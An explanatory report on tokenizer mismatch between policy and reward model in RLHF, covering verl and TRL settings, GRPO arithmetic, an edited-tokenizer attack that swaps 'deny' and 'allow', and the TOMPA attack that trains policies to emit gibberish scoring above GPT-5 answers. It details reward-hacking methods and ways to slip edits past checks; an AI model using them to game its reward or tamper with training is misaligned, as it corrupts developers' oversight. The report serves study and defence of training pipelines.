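# Tokenizer mismatch between policy and reward model in RLHF

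## How a response passes from the policy to the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements of its whole responses. The model being trained, called the policy, generates the responses. The reward model, which developers train on human preferences, takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Training then shifts the policy towards responses with high scores. Both models take in text as integers, and each has its own table that links integers to pieces of text. A tokenizer mismatch occurs when the policy and the reward model assign different text to the same integers, or different integers to the same text.

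The canonical RLHF recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT model of 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three stages: developers fine-tune a base model to answer questions, train a reward model on comparisons between responses, and then run reinforcement learning. The reward model usually starts as a copy of the question-answering model from the first stage. The policy and reward model then share a tokenizer, so token IDs from one are unlikely to be misinterpreted as the other's. The risk is greater when a team uses a reward model from a different family, such as one built on Meta's Llama to score a policy built on Alibaba's Qwen.

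### Tokens, vocabularies and chat templates

A tokenizer splits text into pieces called tokens and replaces each one with an integer, its token ID. The full list of tokens and their IDs is the model's vocabulary. Converting text to IDs is called encoding, and converting IDs back to text is called decoding. Common words often have their own ID, while rarer words span several tokens.

A conversation must also be put into a chat template, the fixed format of roles and markers that a model expects. The markers are special tokens, meaning tokens that signal structure, such as the end of a turn, or that the developers hold in reserve. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), an article on training models that use tools, shows how the Qwen2.5 tokenizer encodes the question "What's 2+2?" and the answer "4.". The question becomes seven token IDs and the answer becomes two, 19 and 13. The formatted conversation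 has 40 IDs, because the template adds 21 for a system message and ten for role names, line breaks and the markers that open and close each turn. A chat reward model also receives its input through such a template, so it scores much more text than the response alone.

Token IDs, special-token conventions and vocabulary versions vary between model families, according to *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026), which describes a system that trains different models on one another's responses. The system therefore decodes each response into text and encodes that text again with the receiving model's tokenizer. Between a policy and a reward model, this conversion is the decode and re-tokenise interface. The two models may also run in separate programs. In verl, an open-source training library, each reward model runs as an independent server,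 according to Ding in *Reward Loop*. The trainer sends it the question and the response and gets a score back.

### One response, start to finish

Two invented vocabularies of eight entries are enough to show the whole loop.

| Token ID | Policy's vocabulary | Reward model's vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (end of turn) | "." |
| 1 | "Par" | "Rome" |
| 2 | "is" | (a space) |
| 3 | "Paris" | "cat" |
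| 4 | "." | "Paris" |
| 5 | "Rome" | (end of turn) |
| 6 | "cat" | "is" |
| 7 | (a space) | "Par" |

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of France.

1. The policy samples the IDs 3, 4, 0.
2. The policy's tokenizer decodes them to "Paris." and leaves out the end-of-turn marker.
3. The reward model's template wraps the prompt and the text in its own markers, and the reward model's tokenizer encodes the response as 4, 0, 5.
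4. The reward model processes those IDs and returns a score, say 4.
5. The trainer adjusts the policy's weights so that the IDs 3, 4, 0 become more likely, or less likely, after this prompt.

The reward model uses its own token IDs only to compute a score. In the last step, the trainer applies that score to the token IDs the policy sampled.

If the program skips the decoding and passes the IDs 3, 4, 0 directly to the reward model, they stand for "catParis." in the reward model's vocabulary. Every ID has an entry there, so the program doesn't crash, and the reward model scores "catParis." as it would any other string. Some IDs would lack an entry only if the policy's vocabulary were the longer one, and the program would then have to stop with an error or apply some rule for handling them.

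### From scores to an update

A raw score of 4 means little until the trainer compares it with something. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced, compares it with the scores of other responses to the same prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a separate network to estimate what score to expect; GRPO saves that network by using the group's average. For a prompt $x$ the policy samples $G$ responses $o_1, \dots, o_G$, the reward model gives them rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, and the advantage of response $i$ is

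$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

When the reward model scores only the complete response, every token in the response gets the same advantage. Here is a group of four in the toy vocabularies, with invented rewards and a correctly working interface:

| Sampled IDs | Text the reward model receives | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | "Paris." | 4 | +0.94 |
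| 1, 2, 4, 0 | "Paris." | 4 | +0.94 |
| 5, 4, 0 | "Rome." | 1 | −0.47 |
| 6, 4, 0 | "cat." | −1 | −1.41 |

The mean is 2. The squared distances from it are 4, 4, 1 and 9, which add up to 18. Dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 2.12. This follows *Klear-Reasoner* (2025), which divides by the group size. Dividing by three, as statisticians often do for samples, would shrink the advantages to 0.82, 0.82, −0.41 and −1.22. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice as one factor that affects the estimate, and adds a small constant to the denominator for groups whose rewards are all nearly equal. Some trainers don't divide by the standard deviation at all. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, for another open-source training library, describes an option to turn the scaling off because it may introduce a bias related to question difficulty. None of these variants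 changes which responses are above the mean.

The update itself works through a probability ratio for each token,

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t} \mid x, o_{i,<t})},$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy as it now stands, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that sampled the response, and $o_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$. GRPO maximises the average of

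$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t} A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

over tokens and responses. A positive advantage pushes the ratio up and a negative one pushes it down, and the clipping removes the incentive to go beyond a small margin $\varepsilon$ in one update. The reward model enters this expression only through $A_i$. Everything else in it refers to the policy's original tokens.

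That separation is harmless as long as the score concerns the text that those tokens spell, but it also makes a mismatch hard to notice. If the IDs for the same group of four are passed on without being decoded to text, the reward model receives "catParis.", "Rome Paris.", an end-of-turn marker followed by "Paris.", and "isParis.". If it gave "isParis." the highest score, GRPO would raise the probability of 6, 4, 0, and the policy would learn to name "cat." as the capital of France while the reward curve climbed. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) builds an attack called TOMPA on this arrangement. The current version of the paper states that the rewards come from altered text, while the objective applies to the tokens that the policy originally generated.

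### The KL penalty

Most descriptions of RLHF add a brake. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and a KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it stood before reinforcement learning. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the standard objective, which in the notation used above is

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x, o)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad D_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(o \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\big].$$

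The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice the trainer takes the tokens that the policy sampled, looks up how probable each was under both models, and compares the logarithms. PPO usually subtracts the result from the reward. GRPO keeps it out of the reward and puts it in the training objective as a separate term, for which Shao and colleagues use a three-part estimate per token:

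$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1.$$

If the policy gives a token probability 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the three-part estimate is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1 = 0.19, and the plain log ratio is 0.69. If the two probabilities are swapped, the three-part estimate is 0.31 and the log ratio is −0.69. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that both estimates average to the same divergence over samples from the current policy, but the three-part estimate varies less and is never negative.

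The penalty for drifting from a reference model is optional. Shao and colleagues trained with a penalty weight of $\beta$ = 0.04, while Lambert lists recent recipes with no such penalty, including those for the GLM-5 and Kimi K3 models. The current version of the TOMPA paper also sets $\beta$ to zero during the attack. When trainers use the penalty, it compares the policy with a reference model that has the same vocabulary, on the policy's own tokens. It can limit how far the policy drifts, but it contains no information about what the reward model received.

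### Where the handover goes wrong

The crudest error is to pass the policy's token IDs to the reward model without decoding them, so that they are misread, as in "catParis.". In the table of four responses, two different ID sequences both spelled "Paris.", and a working interface gave them the same reward. Without decoding, they stand for "catParis." and "Rome Paris." in the reward model's vocabulary, and may be scored quite differently. The reward then depends on how the policy split a word into tokens, which a person reading the response can't see.

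Even when the program uses the right tables, the text may change before it reaches the reward model. Suppose the policy samples 3, 7, 0, which decodes to "Paris" followed by a space, and the reward model's template trims trailing spaces. The reward model scores "Paris", but the token for the space still receives its share of the advantage. The Hugging Face article reports that a real template, Qwen3's, changes the string for the same message depending on its position. It puts an empty reasoning block before an assistant turn with a tool call when that turn is last in the conversation, and leaves the block out once a tool result follows. The article describes this problem in building training sequences for tool use, not in scoring responses, but a reward model's template could make the same kind of change.

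The tokens can also change while the text stays the same. The canonical tokenization of a text is the sequence a tokenizer produces when it encodes that text. For "Paris." in the policy's vocabulary, this is 3, 4, assuming the tokenizer prefers the longer piece. But a policy samples one token at a time and can produce 1, 2, 4 instead. Decoding 1, 2, 4 and encoding the text again gives 3, 4. This is a lossless re-encoding because the text doesn't change.

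This happens with real models. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) ran a base model and its reinforcement-trained version on the same text and inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed. Of the 9,472 inserted tokens, 373, or about 4%, differed from the base model's choice only in tokenization. The figure covers only places where the two models disagree, so it doesn't estimate how often an ordinary response departs from its canonical tokenization.

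A lossless re-encoding does not harm a reward model with its own tokenizer, since every way of splitting "Paris." ends up as the same input. It does cause an error in the policy's trainer. If the policy sampled token IDs 1, 2, 4 but the trainer computes the update on 3, 4, the trainer adjusts the probability of a sequence that the policy never produced. To prevent this, the Hugging Face article recommends token-in, token-out, which means carrying the sampled IDs unchanged from generation to the policy's trainer.

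### Who the attacker is

The handover from policy to reward model is part of what security engineers call a system's "attack surface", meaning all the points where someone could feed it an input that makes it misbehave. Here, the input need not come from a person.

The attacker may be a red-teamer, a researcher who attacks a system to find its weaknesses, such as Zhang and colleagues. It could also be someone with access to the model's files. A tokenizer consists largely of tables on a disk, so swapping entries in the reward model's table would change what that model receives without changing its weights. This possibility is inferred from how the software works, not from a known incident.

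The remaining candidate is the optimiser, the procedure that updates the policy's weights. It has no aims, but it raises the probability of outputs that scored highly, so if the scores have flaws, it will tend to reinforce outputs that benefit from them. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement in what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. According to the paper, strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where high scores no longer reliably indicate quality. Strings like "catParis." are presumably very rare in that data.

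A team that mistakenly passes the policy's raw token IDs to a reward model with a different vocabulary, and then trains as usual, has built the same loop that TOMPA builds on purpose. The reward model scores altered text, and training updates the policy on the original tokens. Ordinary training is less certain to move the policy as far, since it may include a KL penalty or stop early.

A policy that has over-optimised its reward model may repeat itself, switch languages or produce too many special characters, according to publisher Manning's outline of the regularization chapter in Lambert's book. Misread token IDs can make the text that the reward model receives look much the same. An engineer can tell the two problems apart only by printing the policy's own text next to the text that the reward model received, which will match if the only problem is over-optimisation.

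## Training libraries that can pass either text or token numbers

One line in a configuration file can determine whether a reward model receives text or token IDs. The training library verl has supported both.

### The two routes in verl

Three settings look relevant to the choice. verl's *Config Explanation*, last updated on 1 October 2026, lists them as follows.

| Setting | Default | Stated purpose |
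|---|---|---|
| `return_raw_input_ids` | False | Returns the prompt's token IDs without a chat template |
| `return_raw_chat` | False | Returns the prompt as the original chat messages |
| `input_tokenizer` (under the reward model) | The policy's path | Names the tokenizer for decoding to text before the reward model's template is applied; may be null if the templates match |

The reward model is itself off by default, so the last setting has no effect until a team switches the reward model on.

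The first setting looks like the safeguard. A comment beside it advises users to turn it on when the policy and the reward model have different tokenizers. But the code that computes the score doesn't use it. In *fsdp workers*, an undated copy of verl's older worker code hosted on Hugging Face, the reward worker tests only whether `input_tokenizer` is null. If the setting names a tokenizer, the worker takes the text route:

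1. It reads the original chat messages from a field called `raw_prompt`.
2. It decodes the response with the policy's tokenizer and deletes the end marker.
3. It adds the text to the chat as the assistant's message and applies the reward model's chat template.
4. It encodes the result with the reward model's tokenizer and passes it to the reward model.

If the setting is null, the worker skips all four steps and passes the policy's token IDs to the reward model unchanged. The worker does not compare the two vocabularies. If they differ, the reward model would misread the prompt as well as the response, because the IDs cover the whole sequence, including the policy's template markers.

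Null is a sensible choice when the reward model started as a copy of the policy, because conversion would take time and have no benefit. The documentation allows null when the chat templates are identical but doesn't mention the vocabulary at that point, and two models can share a template while numbering their tokens differently. If a team trained a Qwen policy and a Llama reward model on the same in-house template, it would meet the stated condition for null, but the reward model would receive garbled text like "catParis." in place of every response.

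The default is safer because `input_tokenizer` points to the policy's tokenizer, which selects the text route. But that route needs the `raw_prompt` field, and `return_raw_chat`, whose description matches that field, is off by default. GitHub user YixinSong-e posted an error from a run that stopped at this point because `raw_prompt` was missing. Setting `input_tokenizer` to null would remove the error, but if the vocabularies differ, the run would then complete with misread IDs, which is worse than a crash. A team might end up on the wrong route this way, but this is a guess rather than a documented case.

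The text route can also cut off the end of a long response before the reward model scores it, if the reward model's tokenizer splits the text into more tokens than the policy's does. Unless the team sets a maximum length, the older worker limits the reward model's input to the padded length of the policy's sequence, which is 1,024 tokens with verl's default limits of 512 each for prompt and response.

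In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, the first version of the TOMPA paper, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained their attack in verl and deliberately fed the policy's IDs to the reward model. They don't attribute this to any verl setting when describing their setup, so there is no basis for saying that a null `input_tokenizer` led to the attack. Their method also differs from the null route in two ways. Their formula maps only the response, not the prompt, into the reward model's vocabulary. When they paired a Qwen3 policy with a Llama reward model, whose vocabulary is smaller, they also replaced every ID beyond the end of the reward model's table with the last valid one, a step the older worker lacks.

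### What changed in 2026

verl has since replaced this way of computing rewards. In October 2025, Ding's description of the new system, Reward Loop, still warned that its interface might change. By February 2026, Ding described it as verl's default. Its settings have new names, grouped under `reward.reward_model`.

In Reward Loop, a team using a generative reward model (a language model that writes out its verdict) supplies its own scoring function. In Ding's example, that function receives the response as a string, along with a separate tokenizer for the reward model. If the reward model returns only a number, the worker builds the input itself. That input is probably text too, but Ding shows only the call that builds it and not the underlying code.

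The October 2026 settings page still lists the old `input_tokenizer` setting with the same advice about null, as does verl's *Config Explanation* for an earlier release. The *Config Explanation* for siirl, another library built on verl's design, repeats `return_raw_input_ids` with the same default and comment. Whether these old settings still have any effect depends on the installed version, and a team would have to read that version's reward code to find out.

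### TRL and its single tokenizer

TRL's PPO trainer doesn't let users choose between passing text and token IDs to the reward model. According to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, it takes a policy, a reference model, a reward model and a value model, but only one tokenizer. This strongly implies that the reward model receives the policy's token IDs, although the documentation doesn't state this directly. The trainer is now in TRL's experimental module.

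The documented examples avoid this mismatch because they use versions of one small model, Pythia-1B, as both policy and reward model. If someone swapped in a reward model from another family, the training log would do little to reveal the problem. The trainer prints sample prompts and the policy's own text responses with their scores, so a readable response would appear beside a score that the reward model had computed for a different string.

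In its 2025 releases, TRL's GRPO trainer accepted a separate tokenizer for each reward model and used it to re-encode the decoded text. The GRPO plug-in described in *Reward Model*, from the open-source library swift, also builds ordinary text messages and runs the reward model with that model's own template.

As documented, neither verl's older worker nor TRL's PPO trainer rejects a policy and reward model with incompatible tokenizers. At most, a run might crash on a token ID that isn't in the reward model's embedding table.

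### Why teams mix model families

The simplest reason is that the best available reward model may belong to a different model family from the policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 reward models, mostly by having them pick the one correct response out of four. A Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, at 84.1, while Skywork's version built on Qwen3-8B scored 78.4. If a team with a Qwen policy chooses the top-scoring model, its reward model will have a Llama vocabulary.

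Teams with a Llama policy may have a reason to do the reverse, because among the reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, those built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct did better at mathematics than even the 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama. Downloading a reward model also avoids the need to train one, which they say takes 64 GPU-hours per pass through the data for an 8-billion-parameter model and 1,280 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

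Researchers who compare reward models have another reason to pass text, because a fair comparison keeps the policy fixed. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses PPO to train the same small Qwen policy against each reward model, so that any difference in the results comes from the reward model. If the reward models come from several model families, at least one will have a different vocabulary from the policy.

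Malik and colleagues also ran a fixed-policy comparison, but they used only reward models with the policy's tokenizer because using a different one is "complicated to implement". Their policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it by PPO against 17 reward models and averaged the results over nine tasks. Before PPO, the policy scored 54.1.

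| Reward models | Benchmark score | Picking the best of 16 responses | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine sound ones from the Tulu lineage | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu lineage, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Three deliberately poor ones from the Tulu lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

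The third column shows the average task score when the reward model only selects among finished responses. The reward models built on Llama Instruct did this best and also had the highest benchmark scores. But when used for training, they improved the policy by at most 2.3 points, no more than the best of the deliberately poor reward models did. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty.

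All 17 reward models shared the policy's tokenizer, so a vocabulary mismatch can't explain the drop. The experiment compared starting points for the reward model, and only three reward models were built on the one alternative. That alternative is closely related to the policy, since both descend from the same Llama base model. The experiment didn't test a pair as distant as Qwen and Llama.

If a team pairs a Qwen policy with a Llama reward model and the policy barely improves, the interface between them may be faulty, or the reward model may be a poor fit for that policy. A disappointing benchmark result after training is consistent with both, which makes the problem harder to diagnose.

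### One score per response, or one per token

When a library passes text, the reward model usually receives a different number of tokens than the policy produced. This doesn't matter if the reward model gives a single score per response. For example, verl's older worker makes a row of zeros as long as the policy's sequence and writes the score at the position of the last response token, which it finds from the policy's sequence alone.

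Some reward models score every token, and those scores have to be matched to the policy's tokens. The two tokenizers might split the same response differently, for example "unlocked".

| Model | Token | Characters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | "un" | 1–2 | to be found |
| Policy | "locked" | 3–8 | to be found |
| Reward model | "unlock" | 1–6 | +0.6 |
| Reward model | "ed" | 7–8 | −0.2 |

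Both models use two tokens, so a program could copy the scores across in order without raising an error, giving "un" +0.6 and "locked" −0.2. That is wrong because most of "locked" belongs to the text that the reward model scored positively.

Character positions give a common scale. One rule spreads each score evenly over its characters. "unlock" then contributes 0.1 for each of its six characters, and "ed" contributes −0.1 for each of its two. The policy's tokens collect what falls within them:

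- "un" covers two characters of "unlock", which gives 0.2.
- "locked" covers the other four and both characters of "ed", which gives 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.

In general, if policy token $t$ covers the set of characters $c_t$, and reward-model token $s$ covers $d_s$ with score $r_s$, the policy token receives

$$r'_t = \sum_s \frac{|c_t \cap d_s|}{|d_s|}\, r_s.$$

The total stays at 0.4, because the policy's tokens together cover every character exactly once.

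Another rule assigns each token's full score to the policy token that contains the scored token's last character. Both scores then go to "locked", which gets 0.4, and "un" gets nothing. This rule suits a reward model that processes text from left to right, because its score for "unlock" can depend on all six characters and isn't available until the model has processed the last one.

The choice of method affects training. In PPO without discounting, a token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. "un" has a return of 0.4 under all three methods. "locked" has a return of 0.2 when the scores are spread over characters and 0.4 under the last-character rule, but −0.2, with the wrong sign, when the program copies the scores in order.

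Aligning tokens by character position also assumes that both models receive the same text. If one model's template trims a space at the start of the response, every later position shifts by one. Some tokens contain only part of a character, such as one piece of an emoji, so a program has to count bytes instead of characters for these. End markers don't correspond to any character in the response, so they need a separate rule.

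### An edited tokenizer file

Two models that are supposed to share a vocabulary can still match text to token IDs differently if someone has changed a tokenizer file. NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* shows that such a change is easy to make, because the file is typically plain text and Hugging Face's standard loader, AutoTokenizer, doesn't enforce a one-to-one match between strings and IDs.

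NVIDIA's example uses the tokenizer of BERT, an older language model, in which "deny" has the ID 9772 and "allow" has 3499. If an attacker changes the entry for "deny" to 3499, the model receives "deny all unauthorized users" as "allow all unauthorized users", and the person who typed it sees nothing unusual. The attacker could make the change in a shared model repository, in the local cache of downloaded files, or while a team builds the software it will run.

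NVIDIA's example concerns a model in an application, but the same edit would work on the text route between a policy and a reward model. If the attacker edits the reward model's table, the policy writes "deny" and the reward model scores "allow". Training then adjusts the probability of "deny" based on the score for "allow". If the attacker instead edits the copy of the policy's table that the worker uses for decoding, the text is wrong before the reward model's tokenizer encodes it. A single swapped word does narrower damage than a wrong vocabulary, which changes almost every token, but it is harder to notice in a reward curve.

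When the library passes token IDs, the worker does not use the reward model's tokenizer, so editing that tokenizer's file would not change the score.

If an attacker swaps the two words' IDs instead of giving both words the same ID, the table stays one-to-one, and a search for duplicate entries finds nothing. Printing the text may not reveal the change either. verl's older worker prints a sample conversation after applying the reward model's template but before encoding it, so the printout would still contain the word "deny" even if the reward model's table had been edited. The substitution can be found only by checking the IDs themselves or by comparing the file with a trusted copy, for instance by hash.

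## The TOMPA attack: reading one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary

Reading a response in the wrong vocabulary can turn all of it into gibberish. As one would expect, reward models give this gibberish low scores early in training. But Zhang and colleagues kept training a policy on those scores until its gibberish outscored answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 on two leading reward models.

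TOMPA stands for Token Mapping Perturbation Attack. The April 2026 version of the paper and the later revision report the same rewards for this experiment but describe the reward model's input differently, which affects what the result means for an ordinary tokenizer mismatch.

### How the attack works

A token mapping is a fixed rule that replaces each of the policy's token IDs with an ID in the reward model's vocabulary. The identity mapping is the simplest such rule: the number stays the same, and only the vocabulary changes. In the current version, a training step for one prompt runs like this:

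1. The policy samples eight responses as token IDs in its own vocabulary.
2. The program applies the mapping to every ID.
3. The program decodes the mapped IDs with the reward model's tokenizer, which produces gibberish.
4. The program puts the original prompt and the gibberish into the reward model's chat template, encodes the result with the reward model's tokenizer, and gets a score.
5. GRPO compares the eight scores and updates the policy on the IDs that it originally sampled.

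For a response $o_i$ of $T$ tokens, Zhang and colleagues write the middle steps as

$$\tilde{o}_i = \big(\Phi(o_{i,1}), \dots, \Phi(o_{i,T})\big), \qquad y_i = D_R(\tilde{o}_i), \qquad \tilde{R}_i = \mathcal{R}(x, y_i),$$

where $\Phi$ is the mapping, $D_R$ is decoding with the reward model's tokenizer, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward model. They fix $\Phi$ before training and use it for every prompt. This matters because the policy can only learn which IDs pay off if an ID has the same effect each time.

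Reinforcement learning mostly strengthens outputs that a model already produces occasionally. A language model starts out writing fluent text, so without the mapping the policy would rarely produce a gibberish string that a reward model scores highly. The mapping turns fluent responses into gibberish from the first step, so the search starts from gibberish, and small changes to a fluent response become small changes to the gibberish. The attack also runs without a KL penalty.

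According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers who had previously attacked reward models and model judges with gibberish had mostly designed it by hand for one particular weakness, while Adv-RM, an earlier attack based on reinforcement learning, used only readable text. Adv-RM also needed several additional reward models, because it searched for responses that they scored differently than the target did.

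TOMPA uses only the target reward model's scores, not its weights, gradients or internal activations, so in principle it could work against a reward model on someone else's server. But it needs many scores. Each training step uses 64 prompts with eight responses each, or 512 scores, and the training curves in the April version run for 1,500 steps, for a total of 768,000 scored responses of up to 2,048 tokens each. A service that charged for each score or limited their number would hinder an attacker, but an RLHF training loop would not, because it is designed to supply scores in bulk.

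The training prompts are 10,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot. At 64 prompts per step, the policy would train on each one nine or ten times. Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack succeeded with a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and standard GRPO updates, so it didn't depend on unusually aggressive training.

### Scores for the gibberish

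Zhang and colleagues evaluated the attack on 100 prompts from another collection, NoveltyBench, covering randomness, factual knowledge, creative writing and subjective questions. The trained policy wrote eight responses to each prompt, and GPT-5 wrote one reference answer. A third set of inputs consisted of 2,048 token IDs drawn uniformly at random, without any training.

The attack targeted two Skywork reward models. One is built on Llama 3.1 8B and ranked first in the benchmark by Malik and colleagues. The other is built on Qwen3-8B. Each was paired with a policy from the other's model family.

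| | Llama reward model, Qwen policy | Qwen reward model, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attack, mean reward | +33.64 | +16.86 |
| GPT-5 reference answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random token IDs | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Attack at the start of training | about −17 | about −15 |

The columns can't be compared with each other, because every reward model has its own scale. Within a column, the differences do have a meaning if the model was trained in the usual way. The standard training method, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, sets the probability that people prefer response $a$ to response $b$ as

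$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the two scores. The attack's average on the Llama reward model is 16.16 above the reference average. On this reading, the model puts the odds that people would prefer the gibberish at about ten million to one. The gap of 8.74 on the Qwen reward model corresponds to about 6,000 to one. Nobody should take those odds literally, since a reward model learns from pairs of readable responses and has no reason to be well calibrated this far from them. They do show that the gibberish didn't win by a narrow margin.

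The eight scores for each prompt were also close together. On the Llama reward model, the lowest averaged +32.16 and the highest averaged +35.01. This fits the April version's description of the outputs as highly repetitive and deterministic. The policy had never trained on the NoveltyBench prompts, so it seems to have learned a kind of response that scores well after almost any question. If so, the reward model's score for this gibberish hardly depends on the question.

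Zhang and colleagues included random token IDs to test whether these reward models give high scores to anything sufficiently strange. They clearly don't, since even the best of eight random sequences averaged only −2.33 on the Llama reward model. Drawing more random sequences would therefore be very unlikely to produce high-scoring ones, so the training must have found something specific.

Comparing the trained responses with random sequences reveals less about what that something is, because the two differ in which tokens occur, how often each one repeats, and in what order. Shuffling the tokens within a trained response would give a closer comparison, since only their order would change. If the shuffled copy scored as high as the original, the reward model would be reacting to the tokens regardless of their order. If the score fell sharply, the order would matter too.

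The winning responses against the Qwen reward model, decoded with that model's tokenizer, contain Chinese phrases, short Arabic words and pieces of computer code such as "assertNotNull", run together and repeated. The policy's tokenizer decodes the same token numbers into different text. A printed example scored +21.38, while GPT-5's answer to the same prompt scored +9.44. Against the Llama reward model, the decoded responses are mostly reserved special tokens, mixed with short fragments of strings. The printed example scored +36.75, compared with +15.06 for GPT-5.

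### The course of training

The bottom row of the table comes from the training curves in the April version, where Zhang and colleagues describe the policy's first outputs as random sequences. These outputs do far worse than actual random sequences, scoring about −17 against −3.42 on the Llama reward model and about −15 against −7.94 on the Qwen one.

Part of the gap may come from the prompts, since the curves use the training prompts and the random sequences were scored on the evaluation prompts. The inputs also differ because the policy starts out writing ordinary language, in which a few tokens are very common and certain tokens regularly follow others. The identity mapping preserves those patterns but changes the words. The resulting gibberish is possibly much shorter than 2,048 tokens, and both reward models apparently score it lower than uniformly random tokens.

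The policy's average reward from the Llama reward model rose about 50 points from there by the end of training. The rise was slow for the first 500 steps, or about a quarter of a million scored responses at 512 per step. The average then surged once the policy had found combinations that worked, and it passed the level of the GPT-5 answers before step 1,500.

GRPO can make progress even when all the responses score very low, because it compares responses only within a group. If eight responses score between −18 and −16, the one at −16 still gets a positive advantage. The absolute reward, the only sign that something is badly wrong, doesn't affect the advantage.

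A team with an accidental mismatch of the same kind would start similarly. Its policy would write fluently but receive rewards far below zero, and the reward curve would then begin to rise, as it does in a healthy run.

### The last 256 tokens

The trained responses consist of repeated patterns, but their scores do not rise evenly with each repetition. Zhang and colleagues cut the responses off at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the shortened versions. According to the April version, both reward models gave low or negative scores to anything under 1,024 tokens. On the Llama reward model, the score was still only about +7 at 1,792 tokens, well below the GPT-5 average of +17.48, but the last 256 of the 2,048 tokens raised it above +30.

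The April version attributes this to a length-dependent failure in the reward models. The current version narrows the claim. Its list of contributions mentions the length effect only for the Llama reward model.

Length may not be the cause even there, because cutting a response at 1,792 tokens also removes its ending. Reward models of this type usually compute their score from the internal state at the final position, so the last few tokens could affect it disproportionately, and a policy optimized this strongly might well learn a special ending. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would separate the two explanations, because a score that stayed high would point to the ending rather than the length.

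Training also didn't reward the policy for making shorter versions of its responses score well, because only whole responses were scored, with a limit of 2,048 tokens. The jump at exactly that length therefore probably reflects the training limit more than any threshold inside the reward model. Capping the reward model's input, for example at the 1,024 tokens that verl's older worker allows by default, would keep these particular responses from scoring well but wouldn't necessarily stop the attack. A policy trained under the shorter cap might learn patterns that score well within it.

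### Two accounts of what the reward model received

In April, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the mapped token IDs went directly into the reward model. In the revision, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, they write that the program first decodes the mapped IDs into text, then applies the reward model's template and tokenizer. The toy vocabularies from the start of the report show how much the results of these two procedures can differ.

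Suppose the policy samples the IDs 7, 6, 0, which in its own vocabulary are a space, "cat" and an end-of-turn marker. In the reward model's vocabulary, the same IDs are "Par", "is" and ".".

| | April version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Mapped IDs | 7, 6, 0 | 7, 6, 0 |
| Next step | None | Decode to "Paris." and encode again |
| Response IDs that the reward model processes | 7, 6, 0 | 4, 0 |

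In both accounts, the policy wrote "cat" and the reward model scored tokens that spell "Paris." as text. In the April account, those tokens split the word in a way the reward model's own tokenizer never would, while in the current account they are the canonical tokenization, as if someone had typed the text.

The practical consequences differ too. If the April account is right, the attack needs a program that accepts token IDs, so in practice the attacker must control the training code. The high scores might also depend on sequences that no typed text can produce. In that case, a working decode and re-tokenise interface would block those sequences, and the experiment would come close to directly showing what happens when a team leaves that interface out.

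If the current account is right, anyone who can send text to the reward model can send it the gibberish and get the high score, even if the interface is sound. It would also mean that the experiment reproduces a different fault, in which the policy's IDs are decoded with the wrong tokenizer and everything afterwards is done correctly. In verl's older worker, a team could presumably cause this by setting `input_tokenizer` to the reward model's tokenizer instead of the policy's. The current account is worse news about reward models because it leaves a team with no easy repair.

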